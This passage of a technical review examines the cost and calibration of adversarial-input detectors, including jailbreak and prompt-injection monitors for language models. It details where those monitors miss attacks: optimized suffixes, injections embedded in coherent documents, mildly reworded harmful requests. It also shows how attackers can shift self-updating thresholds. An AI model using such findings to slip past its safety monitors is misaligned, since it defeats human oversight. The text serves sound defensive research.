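*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) detects attacks by tracing which neurons (individual values in a network's layers) contributed most to an image classifier's answer. It starts from the neuron for the predicted class, whose value is a sum of contributions from the layer before. It sorts these contributions and keeps the largest until they make up a set share of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the share is 80%, it keeps the first two. It repeats this for each neuron that made a kept contribution, back to the first layer. The selected neurons form the input's path. A small classifier compares this path with the neurons that training images of the predicted class normally use, and a poor match suggests an attack.

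Usually fewer than 5% of neurons are on the path, so the detector adds at most about 30% to the arithmetic on AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier. When the detector runs in software, though, the overhead was 15.4-fold on AlexNet and 50.7-fold on the 50-layer ResNet50. A processor can do most of a classifier's arithmetic in parallel, but sorting and adding up contributions is much harder to parallelize. The detector must also store every contribution, which takes 9 to 420 times as much memory, and it can't begin tracing until the classifier has finished.

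Gan and colleagues therefore designed and simulated additional circuits for an AI chip, which increased the chip's area by 5.2%. The best-known result, an overhead of about 2%, is for the fastest version of the detector on AlexNet. This version compares values with a fixed cut-off instead of sorting them, and it processes one layer while the chip computes the next. On the 18-layer ResNet18, the same version took 2.1 times as long as the classifier alone. The most accurate version took 12.3 times as long on AlexNet and 195 times as long on ResNet18, even with the added circuits.

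Most of the saving therefore came from simplifying the calculation. On AlexNet, the simplest version's AUROC was up to about 5 points lower than the most accurate version's. Tracing only the last three layers was a better compromise there, because it was almost as accurate as tracing all eight and took only 1.1 times the classifier's running time.

The increases in time and energy also differed. Processing one layer while the chip computes the next hides the delay but doesn't reduce the work. On AlexNet, the fastest version added 2.1% to the running time and 16% to the energy. On a chip that used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the extra time was the same but the extra energy was 33%. Neither increase can be determined from an operation count such as RLT's 0.491 billion.

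### Timings from an industrial benchmark

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that protect industrial monitoring systems. These systems look for faults, theft and other anomalies in sensor records, and the attacker alters an anomalous record so that it passes as normal. The researchers trained six such systems on data from electric car charging stations and a test rig that imitated a clean room. They then built a separate model, altered records to fool it, and used the same records against the six systems. With the largest alterations, one system caught 51% of charging anomalies, down from 92%.

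Existing detectors did badly across systems and attacks. Meskini and colleagues measured them with the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Rounding the sensor values and checking whether the prediction changed gave an F1 of 0.79 with one clean-room system but 0.14 with another, and at most 0.17 on the charging data. An isolation forest trained without attacks scored between 0.33 and 0.42. MANDA, a method designed for network intrusion detection, scored between 0 and 0.57 on the clean-room data, depending on the system it protected.

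Some of these failures may come from the threshold rather than the score. The detectors that compared predictions before and after altering the input all used a threshold of 0.1 for every system and dataset. A threshold based on each system's scores on benign inputs might have worked better.

Detectors trained on attacked records did much better. The best used CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, and scored 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data, including on attacks it was not trained on. A small neural network trained the same way scored up to 0.92 on the charging data but at most 0.66 on the clean-room data.

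Meskini and colleagues report measured resource use only for these two detectors. Each used about 2.5% to 3% of the processor, less than 0.0001 seconds and less than 0.00004 kilowatt-hours. The energy limit equals 144 joules, and a processor that used that much in 0.0001 seconds would draw 1.4 megawatts. The two limits must therefore refer to different amounts of work, so they don't give a usable figure for energy per input. The neural network's time and energy use also peaked occasionally during one of the attacks.

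The timings support the claim that a small trained classifier is fast. They exclude the computation needed to generate attacked records and retrain, which Meskini and colleagues list as a limitation. An operator would have to repeat this work whenever the sensors or the attacks changed enough to make the detector unreliable. The isolation forest does not need attacked records, but it detected attacks poorly.

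### A driving system with an inexpensive state and a costly one

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a defence on the Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer. The defence protects a vision model that detects objects in a car's camera images. The attacker attaches a printed pattern to a stop sign so that the model no longer detects the sign.

The defence tracks each object and predicts where it should appear in the next image. Objects normally shrink or leave the view gradually, so if one vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three images, the defence treats this as a possible attack. It then runs up to ten variants of the vision model, one at a time, until one finds the missing object. Each variant has randomly altered weights and receives an image with its pixels shuffled in small blocks, so a pattern that fools one variant often fails on another.

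If k variants run, the processing time relative to the vision model alone is

1.03 + 1.21 × k.

When nothing looks suspicious, k is zero and the overhead is 3%. The table shows the measured speeds.

| State | Relative time | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 1.03× | 68.7 |
| Under attack, average | 5.08× | 13.9 |
| Alternative version with ten variants always running | 13.11× | 5.4 |

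The average under attack corresponds to between three and four variants per image, according to the formula. The 3% figure is uncertain because these speeds and ratios imply that the undefended model processes about 70.8 images a second, but Wu and colleagues elsewhere give 66.9, which is slower than the defended system. The gap between the two baselines is larger than the overhead, so the extra computation when there is no attack is small, but its exact size is unclear.

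The extra computation did protect against the attack. In an outdoor test, the undefended model missed the sign in every image taken from 4 to 8 metres away. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of images when the variants ran only on demand, and in 2.5% when they always ran.

### Triggering the costly state on purpose

Instead of hiding a sign, an attacker could try to slow the car's computer, which would be an energy-latency attack in NIST's taxonomy. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but their formula gives the maximum processing time. If no variant finds the missing object, all ten run, and processing takes 13.13 times as long as with the vision model alone, or about 185 milliseconds per image instead of 15. That exceeds the 100 milliseconds Wu and colleagues use as a typical deadline for this kind of system, although the average under attack, 72 milliseconds, is within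 it.

If the vision model briefly reports an object that isn't there, the object's disappearance can start the variants, which will usually fail to find it. After repeated failures, the defence issues a warning and switches the variants off. This limits the wasted computation but leaves the car with only the vision model, which the attacker may already know how to fool.

Wu and colleagues simulated a car and reduced the rate at which it processed images, as a shortage of computing power would. At 20 to 30 km/h, this made almost no difference. At 40 km/h, the on-demand version missed more stop signs when it processed only 5 to 10 images a second, a range that includes the worst-case rate of 5.4. At 5.4 images a second, the car travels about two metres between images. The always-on version missed no stop signs. It needs a lot of computation all the time, but an attacker can't increase that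 amount by making an input look suspicious.

Ordinary traffic can also start the variants by mistake, which the three-image wait is meant to prevent. If all ten variants ran in 1% of ordinary images, the average overhead would rise from 3% to about 15%. Shortening the wait from three images to one reduced the attack's success rate from 5.8% to 3.3% of images, but the variants then started almost every time an object was momentarily lost. Choosing the length of the wait therefore involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing a threshold.

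Attackers could also increase the computation a cascade uses by triggering escalations. Anthropic's estimated overhead of about 1% would rise to about 18% if the probe escalated every exchange. However, a large service can spread the extra computation from one attacker over many users' traffic, while a car's computer has to process whatever its own cameras capture.

### Reading power use from outside the model

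*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) describes a detector for small devices whose owners license a model they cannot inspect. The power a microcontroller draws depends slightly on the values it is processing, so an attack that changes the model's internal values also changes the power draw. The owner adds a resistor to the supply line and records the voltage across it while the device runs the model's last layer.

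The detector filters the recording to a narrow band around 26.25 MHz and correlates it with a benign recording for the class the model predicted. A statistical test then compares the result with about 100 correlations from other benign inputs, and the detector flags the input if the p-value is below 0.00001. In tests with 318,400 inputs on two microcontrollers, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

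The model took 0.96 milliseconds per input. When the same microcontroller also ran the detector and held back the prediction until the check had finished, the total was about 2.6 milliseconds, or 2.7 times as long. The added 1.64 milliseconds may not matter to the user. The detector always analyses 5,000 voltage samples, so its running time should hardly depend on the model. For a model that needed 100 milliseconds, the detector would add less than 2%.

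Moving the analysis to a second board made it much slower, because the device has to send 10,000 bytes for every input. The total time was 12.6 milliseconds over the fastest connection and 871 milliseconds over the slowest. Paul and Zuzak calculated the transfer times from the connection speeds rather than measuring them.

They also describe a passive mode, in which the device releases each prediction at once and the second board raises any alarm later. This adds almost no delay to the prediction, but the device may act on it before the alarm arrives. A device running continuously would make about 900 predictions in the time the slowest connection takes to deliver one result, so the second board would have to skip most of them or fall steadily further behind.

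The reported accuracy and speed may also come from different set-ups. Capturing a 26.25 MHz signal directly requires at least 52.5 million samples a second. The external converter takes 105 million samples a second, but the converters inside the microcontrollers take only about 5 million. It is therefore uncertain whether the 2.6-millisecond version matches the published detection rate.

Paul and Zuzak count only delay as overhead. On a battery-powered device, the energy used by the converter and the second board could matter more. The owner also has to record new benign traces whenever the hardware changes or the model changes substantially, and from time to time as the device ages.

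### A small overhead with worse detection

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reports one of the lowest overheads under attack. Its method, Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP), protects a classifier that detects attacks in network traffic. AFP tries to mislead attackers who send slightly different traffic and watch how the system reacts, but it doesn't flag inputs.

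AFP monitors signals such as response time and processor use. After a sudden change, it compares recent traffic with a benign baseline to find which features have moved. It then adds random noise to each feature i, between −ε_i and ε_i, where

ε_i = ε_base + α × δ_i.

Here δ_i is how far the feature has moved from its baseline, and α sets how strongly AFP responds. The noise is meant to make it hard to infer the system's decision rule from its reactions.

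The defense increased the time needed to classify a set of flows (records of network connections) by about 6% in one attack scenario, from 4.44 to 4.70 seconds, and by 2.7% in another. In a third scenario, with only 100 flows, the defended system was 0.8% faster, which Ennaji and colleagues attribute to measurement noise.

These totals do not show how much AFP would slow the system if an attacker triggered it often. AFP acted on only 100 of 1,314,720 flows. If the additional 0.26 seconds all came from those 100, each took about 2.6 milliseconds longer, compared with 0.0034 milliseconds to classify an ordinary flow, and frequent triggering would slow the system drastically. But if the time went on monitoring all the traffic, AFP added only about 0.0002 milliseconds per flow, and frequent triggering might barely slow the system.

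AFP's low overhead has little value in these tests because the classifier caught fewer attacks with AFP than without it. In the first scenario, AFP raised the classifier's accuracy from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the share of attack flows it caught fell from 18% to 3%. About 11% of the flows were attacks, so a system that called every flow benign would also have been 89.1% accurate. In the other two scenarios, the share caught fell from 95% to 42% and from 10% to 1%.

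### The costs on common terms

The table gives total running time as a multiple of the time without the defence, so 1.00× means no overhead. It includes the maximum for AdROD calculated above. For AdvScan, it assumes that the device waits for the check before releasing a prediction.

| Defence | Hardware | Ordinary traffic | Under attack | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy, fastest version | Simulated chip | 1.02× to 2.1× | About the same | Tests on a physical chip |
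| Ptolemy, most accurate version | Simulated chip | 12.3× to 195× | About the same | Tests on a physical chip |
| Best two detectors of Meskini and colleagues | Not named | Under 0.1 ms, with no baseline for a ratio | Similar, with peaks for one detector | Retraining, energy per input |
| AdROD, on demand | Jetson AGX Xavier | 1.03× | 5.08× on average, up to 13.1× | Energy, deliberate triggering |
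| AdROD, always on | Jetson AGX Xavier | 13.1× | 13.1× | Energy |
| AdvScan, on the device | Two microcontrollers | 2.7× | 2.7× | Energy, recalibration |
| AdvScan, on a second board | Microcontroller, external converter and second board | 13× to 904× | 13× to 904× | Energy, measured transfer times |
| AFP | Not named | Not measured separately | 0.99× to 1.06× | Energy, frequent triggering |

Ptolemy's fastest version, when run on AlexNet, and AdROD, when idle, come closest to supporting the claim that detection adds negligible computation on ordinary traffic. In the same table, however, the added computation is not negligible for Ptolemy on a deeper classifier or for AdROD under attack. The ratios also depend on the speed of the protected model, and AdvScan's would fall sharply if its model were slower.

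None of these tests included a detection threshold that updates during use. The malware defence described earlier had one, but its timings omitted feature extraction. Updates can also cause occasional pauses. SPOT's refits took nearly 20 milliseconds each on a laptop, longer than AdROD takes for a whole image in its idle state.

### A measurement that would settle the dispute

A convincing test would run the complete system, including the threshold updates, on the device where it will be used. It would alternate runs with and without the detector on the same inputs, so that changes in the machine's speed affected both equally. Without this alternation, the difference between two baselines can hide an overhead of 3%, as it does for AdROD.

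The test needs three streams of inputs. One would contain enough ordinary traffic to include false alarms and benign shifts. Another would contain attacks that try to fool the protected model. The third would contain inputs chosen to trigger the check that uses the most computation as often as possible. For each stream, the researchers should report throughput, memory, energy per input and the delay for the slowest 1% of inputs. They should use the same threshold for these measurements as for the TPR and FPR, because a stricter threshold can make a defence appear to need less computation by starting the second check less often. They should report human labelling separately.

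Whether the overhead is acceptable depends on the device's limits. For AdROD, it would be acceptable if the computer still processed each image within 100 milliseconds on the third stream. With up to ten variants, the computer would take longer than that. According to the formula, a cap of four variants would keep the time below 90 milliseconds, but the researchers would also have to measure how many more attacks succeed with that cap.

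## Whether a threshold keeps its error rates when traffic changes

A detector that runs fast enough also has to keep its error rates when traffic changes. RLT's false positive rate returned to its target after recalibration on altered images, but Yun and colleagues did not check how many attacks it still caught at the new thresholds. Several 2026 studies measured both false positives and missed attacks. Old thresholds often flagged far more benign inputs than intended. New thresholds usually brought the false positive rate back near its target, but some detectors then missed most attacks.

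### Jailbreak detectors calibrated on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. One of them, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At every layer, it sorts the references by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the closest benign ones. For example, if the three closest benign references rank 1st, 3rd and 7th, the average is 3.67. It would be 2 if no malicious reference ranked ahead of them. An isolation forest then detects prompts whose averages form an unusual pattern across the layers.

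GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which is how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. It scores the prompt by how similar this gradient is to the typical gradient for unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the layer values for patterns related to refusal. The fourth detector was a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts. For comparison, the researchers added a filter that measures perplexity over short windows of text.

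The protected models were Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks came from twelve published families, including optimized suffixes, translations into Zulu, persuasive rewordings and prompts that another language model had refined. None of the attacks targeted the detectors.

The researchers set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had sent to a chatbot. MTK flagged 11.6% of these prompts on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. The probe, GradSafe and the perplexity filter also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did so on three. On benign prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

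A calibration set of 200 prompts is small, but the researchers estimate that chance alone would rarely push the measured rate above about 9%, and most of the results were higher. MTK's false positive rate was also lower when its threshold came from equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

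Dolly was a poor choice for calibrating MTK and the probe in particular, because their benign reference prompts included other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore looked unusually safe, and the threshold came out too low. Calibrating on separate prompts did not prevent this, because they came from the same source.

### How much detection recalibration costs

When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's FPR fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell too. The table shows the results for Llama-2, with TPR and AUROC averaged over the twelve attack families.

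| Detector | FPR with Dolly threshold | TPR with Dolly threshold | TPR, recalibrated to 5% FPR | TPR, recalibrated to 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 93.5% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 95.0% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% | 93.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% | 89.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% | 57.4% |

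MTK seemed to catch nearly every attack, but only while it also flagged almost a quarter of real users' benign prompts. GradSafe's detection rate fell less because its false-positive rate had started much closer to the target.

The results at an FPR of 1% are worse. On all four models, every detector that reads internal signals missed more than half of the attacks on average. The highest average TPR was 41.6%, from the probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest average AUROC, 96.2% on the same model, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. These figures are somewhat imprecise because 1% of 500 benign prompts is only five, and the measured FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%.

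### How a high AUROC can go with a low TPR

The SAA family of attacks adds an optimized suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 94.2% against SAA but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at an FPR of 5.4%. A slightly lower threshold caught all of them and raised the FPR to 7.6%. These two points are enough to roughly sketch the score distribution.

| Range of scores | Benign prompts, per 1,000 | SAA attacks, per 1,000 |
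|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 54 | 114 |
| Just below the threshold | 22 | 886 |
| Lower | 924 | 0 |

Every attack scores higher than 924 of the 1,000 benign prompts, so a random attack outscores a random benign prompt about 94% of the time. But the highest benign scores determine the threshold, and most attacks score just below it. The AUROC gives every benign prompt the same weight, so the few highest-scoring ones barely affect it.

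If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 94.2% would correspond to a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%. The SAA scores are bunched together instead. This might have been because the published SAA prompts all contain the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts with their suffixes and 93.5% without them, so the suffixes were lowering the scores.

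On Llama-2, an operator could catch the SAA attacks by accepting about 40% more false alarms. On Llama-3, MTK caught only 0.2% of them, and that result was less sensitive to chance variation in the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues call both cases operating-point failures because the scores mostly rank attacks above benign prompts. They contrast these with ranking failures, such as HiddenDetect on Llama-3, which had an AUROC of 9% for SAA. Most benign prompts scored higher than the attacks in that case, so any threshold that caught many attacks would also have flagged most benign prompts.

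The problem also affected attacks other than SAA. Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 85% or more but a TPR below 20% at an FPR of 5%.

### Differences between chat datasets

Prompts from real users are better for calibration than curated ones, but they vary from one service to another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of real conversations. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

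The two sets differ in ways that could affect scores. About 46% of WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of LMSYS prompts, and 28% of LMSYS prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal details. In a service with a million inputs a day, using the WildChat thresholds on traffic like LMSYS would cause 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

The stricter LMSYS thresholds also let more attacks through. Karne tested them on 344 harmful requests that the model Gemma 4 refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more mildly. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, missed 245 of these with its WildChat threshold and 330 with its LMSYS threshold. WildGuard, another text classifier, missed 177 and 258, respectively.

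The gap between synthetic and real conversations can be much larger. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) extended GradSafe to conversations by scoring short stretches of the user's messages and taking the highest score. A threshold chosen using 183 benign conversations written by a language model flagged more than 90% of 2,000 benign WildChat conversations.

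Length probably explains part of this. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two user messages, while many of the real ones were longer. Each extra message is another chance for a high score, so an operator could set separate thresholds for short and long conversations. But the AUROC against the same human-written jailbreaks also fell, from 98% to 76%. Recalibration could reduce false alarms without restoring that separation. Scoring one message at a time worked best on the human-written attacks. Even with that method, the AUROC was about 50% against 149 successful attacks that an automated system had spread over several messages, so no threshold would have done better than guessing.

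### Prompt-injection detectors with frozen thresholds

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests what happens when an operator never updates a threshold, using three small prompt-injection classifiers: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign standalone prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of input.

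The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. All three classifiers missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreak prompts. Their miss rates were much higher when the attack was hidden in an email or a table. Some of these hidden instructions told the model to insert scams or misinformation. Others, which Biswas calls hijack attacks, changed how it responded, for example by making it translate or encode its answer.

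The table compares the frozen threshold with one recalibrated to flag 1% of the benign inputs in each test.

| Detector and attack | Missed, frozen threshold | Benign inputs flagged, frozen threshold | AUROC | Missed after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2, jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.3% | 98.6% | 14.1% |
| ProtectAI-v2, scams and misinformation | 65.0% | 39.7% | 44.4% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2, hijack | 69.3% | 39.7% | 42.4% | 99.3% |
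| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), scams and misinformation | 21.7% | 14.5% | 89.4% | 68.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), hijack | 69.3% | 14.5% | 62.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), hijack | 96.7% | 2.7% | 58.5% | 100% |

Recalibration increased the miss rate for every attack hidden in a document. The frozen thresholds had been strict enough to flag too many benign documents, and that strictness also caught some attacks that the recalibrated thresholds missed.

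The classifiers gave nearly all the missed attacks a very low probability of being attacks. Biswas measured this by averaging 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is that probability. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. Biswas notes that this is partly because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack is missed only if its p is below the threshold. But the average p of the missed attacks was lower still, at about 0.001 to 0.007, which is between 2 and 30 times lower than the threshold.

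A threshold of 0.0005 would catch low-scoring attacks if benign documents scored even lower, but the benign and attack scores overlap. ProtectAI-v2's frozen threshold flagged 39.7% of benign documents but only 30.7% of hijack attacks, which is worse than flagging documents at random. Lowering the threshold enough to catch most of the attacks it missed would also flag a large share of the remaining benign documents. A cascade that escalates only uncertain inputs would not help either, because the classifier's scores for these attacks do not fall in the uncertain range.

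Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, as a judge of whether each input contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of hijack attacks despite an AUROC of 90.9%. It flagged only 0.1% of benign documents instead of the intended 1%, so the threshold was too strict in this case and lowering it should help, though the improvement might be modest. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a judge with this AUROC would catch about a third of the attacks at an FPR of 1%.

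Further tests suggest why the classifiers' scores fail. ProtectAI-v2 gave one set of harmless-looking instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone, but only 0.070 inside a document. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instructions and 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. The coherence of the surrounding text therefore lowered the score, rather than its length.

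Biswas took all the documents from one benchmark, BIPIA, and used only 60 attacks of one kind and 150 of the other. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested more detectors and more kinds of input, running 15 detectors on BIPIA and on the data that tools return to AI agents in two other benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. To compare detection fairly, he set a separate threshold for each benchmark that gave an FPR of 1% on the benign inputs used in the test, so an operator could not do better by recalibrating to that rate.

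Even with these ideal thresholds, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, but it caught only 37.7% on BIPIA. Liu attributes much of the difference to training data. PIGuard's included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, while Horizon-Labs had trained on inputs that resembled an agent's tool outputs.

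With its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of the benign outputs in AgentDojo. One was a message confirming a password update, which scored 1.00. An agent usually needs several tool outputs to finish a task, so these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. For the same reason, an FPR of 1% per output could affect considerably more than 1% of tasks.

### A malware filter and unfamiliar software

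Changes in benign inputs can also undo the savings from a cascade. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a filter that decides which new programs to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malware can do no harm. The main classifier, MalConv, reads a program's raw bytes and was trained on Windows malware and on benign programs built with certain software development tools.

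With a threshold of 0.5, MalConv sent 0.09% of benign programs built with familiar tools to the sandbox. It sent 29.9% of the 3,634 benign programs built with Microsoft tools that were missing from the training data. The sandbox would have to run about 330 times as many benign programs, even though nobody had attacked the filter.

Raising the threshold would not have fixed this. MalConv gave 18% of the unfamiliar benign programs a score above 0.999, and its TPR was zero at every FPR of 1% or less, even though its AUROC was 95.8%. A version that read whole files instead of the first two megabytes sent 31% of these benign programs to the sandbox. It had apparently learned to recognize both the development tools and the malware.

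A model based on decision trees, which used features of a program's structure, worked much better. It had an AUROC of 99.96% on the unfamiliar programs and caught 99.2% of the malware. Canale recommends running such a model alongside the one that reads raw bytes.

Canale also compared a static model with one retrained every month. Both used decision trees and were initially trained on three months of programs from 2019. The target false positive rate was 0.1%.

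| Month | FPR, static | FPR, retrained | TPR, static | TPR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| January 2020 | 0.35% | 0.34% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| February 2020 | 0.62% | 0.03% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| May 2020 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| July 2020 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| September 2020 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 96.2% | 99.5% |

The static model's FPR reached six times its target, but its AUROC never fell below 99.86%, so an operator who monitored only the AUROC would have noticed almost nothing. Retraining made hardly any difference in January. In February it corrected the FPR but reduced detection somewhat. It helped more in the later months, when malware families missing from the original training data had become common. Retraining changes both the score and the threshold, so these results do not show how well a new threshold would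 have worked with the old model.

### When a new threshold was enough

Radio signals from ships provide a clearer example of successful recalibration. Ships broadcast their identity over radio, but the system doesn't check whether it is genuine. In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) recognize transmitters by small differences in their hardware. They recorded signals in the Istanbul Strait, trained a detector on known ships to flag transmitters it had never seen, and tested it at least ten days later.

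The detector measures how far each signal is from the ten most similar signals of known ships. It then computes p, the share of calibration signals that were farther away, and updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + log(0.095 / p)).

A signal with p = 0.01 adds 2.25 to the total, while a typical signal with p = 0.5 subtracts 1.66. The detector raises an alarm if the total reaches the threshold within 50 signals, so a consistent pattern of strange signals is more likely to trigger an alarm than a single one.

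If the known ships' signals stay the same, the logarithm should average −1.354. It averaged −1.352 on signals from the original recording session but only about −0.74 after ten days. Signals from known ships looked less familiar by then, so their totals reached the old threshold more often. An operator can measure this change using only genuine traffic.

The old threshold was set for an FPR of 5% but gave 20.9%. The researchers set a new one using the first quarter of the known ships' later signals, which had arrived within 4.7 hours. On the remaining traffic, the FPR was 5.3% and the detector caught 88.8% of unknown transmitters. The FPR varied from 3.0% to 9.2% across five separately trained versions of the detector. A threshold set on only the first tenth of the signals was too strict, with an FPR of 2.2% and a TPR of 71.4%.

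The new threshold worked because the scores still ranked unknown transmitters above known ones. Across the ten days, the AUROC of the same trained networks fell only from 96.7% to 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. At a stricter target FPR of 1%, even a threshold chosen with the test data would have caught only 63.7% of the unknown transmitters. The method also assumes that the traffic used for recalibration is genuine.

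### When the score has to change

Changing a threshold, whether by hand or through the update rules described earlier, moves the boundary between flagged and accepted inputs but doesn't change their ranking. If every threshold that meets the FPR target misses most attacks, the operator has to accept more false alarms or change the score.

Karne tested both options on Qwen3Guard. The original classifier caught 24% of a set of mildly worded harmful requests at an FPR of 1%, and 68% when he loosened the threshold to an FPR of 10%. He then retrained it on blunt and mild versions of both harmful and harmless requests. The retrained version caught 89% at an FPR of 1%, more than the original caught at 10%. But it also flagged 9.4% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, while the original flagged 0.4%.

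Tehabsim and colleagues changed MTK's score by replacing 200 of its malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks. After recalibration to an FPR of 5%, MTK's detection of SAA attacks on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average TPR on the other attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A new score therefore needs testing on both old and new attacks.

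Adding another score may be safer than altering one that works for other attacks. The perplexity filter flagged every SAA attack on three of the four models at a target FPR of 1%, although it missed most attacks of other kinds. If the system flags an input when either score is high, each score needs a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same. Karne found that the stricter thresholds can cancel the benefit of combining scores. With the total FPR held at 1%, none of the 21 pairs of monitors he combined this way did better than the best single monitor.

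An operator can find out which remedy a detector needs by recalibrating it on recent benign inputs and then measuring its TPR for each kind of attack. If the TPR is high, as it was for the ships, the threshold was the problem. If the TPR is low but rises steeply at a slightly higher FPR, as it did for SAA on Llama-2, the score may still be useful for the first check in a cascade. If the AUROC is close to 50%, the operator needs a different score. The operator cannot distinguish these cases using benign traffic alone, because recalibration can bring the FPR back to its target in all of them.

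## Whether attackers can exploit a threshold that moves

The new threshold for the ship detector worked because the traffic used for recalibration was genuine. When a threshold updates itself from live traffic, some of that traffic comes from attackers, who may be able to move the threshold as well as evade it.

### How a constant flag rate lets attacks through

A rolling 99% quantile flags 1% of traffic even during a surge of attacks. Suppose attacks on the service with a million inputs a day grow from 100 to 100,000, or 10% of traffic, and every attack scores higher than every benign input. The score separates the two groups perfectly, but the detector still flags only 10,000 inputs, all of them attacks, and lets the other 90,000 attacks through.

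The threshold rises quickly when attacks make up 10% of inputs. The top 1% of a 19,999-score window contains about 200 scores, and 200 attacks arrive within about 2,000 inputs, or three minutes. From then on, the threshold lies among the attack scores. Once the window has refilled, after about half an hour, the threshold is higher than 90% of those scores.

Adaptive conformal inference fails in the same way if the operator has no labels and counts every flag as a false alarm. With the earlier settings (a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005), three flags in quick succession make the threshold infinite for a while. When 10% of inputs are attacks, about three arrive among the first 30 inputs, and the detector then flags nothing for about 70 more. It flags the next attack, and the threshold becomes infinite again. This cycle repeats about every 100 inputs, so the detector flags roughly one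 attack in ten. The rule's long-run guarantee still holds, but it now ensures only that the detector flags 1% of all inputs.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged, of 100,000 | Benign inputs flagged, of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the 99th percentile of benign scores | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| Rolling 99% quantile of all scores | 10,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference, every flag counted as an error | about 10,000 | almost none |
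| Adaptive conformal inference with correct labels | nearly all | about 9,000 |

The fixed threshold produces 109,000 flags a day instead of about 10,000, so in a cascade the second check would have to run about 11 times as often.

Attackers could also push a rolling quantile down by sending many inputs with very low scores. If such inputs made up half of all traffic, the top 1% of all scores would be the top 2% of benign scores, and the FPR would double.

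### Gradual poisoning

Leaving flagged scores out of the update prevents the failure in the first example, because the detector flags every attack from the start. But attackers can respond by sending inputs that the detector only just accepts. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how far such inputs can move a detector.

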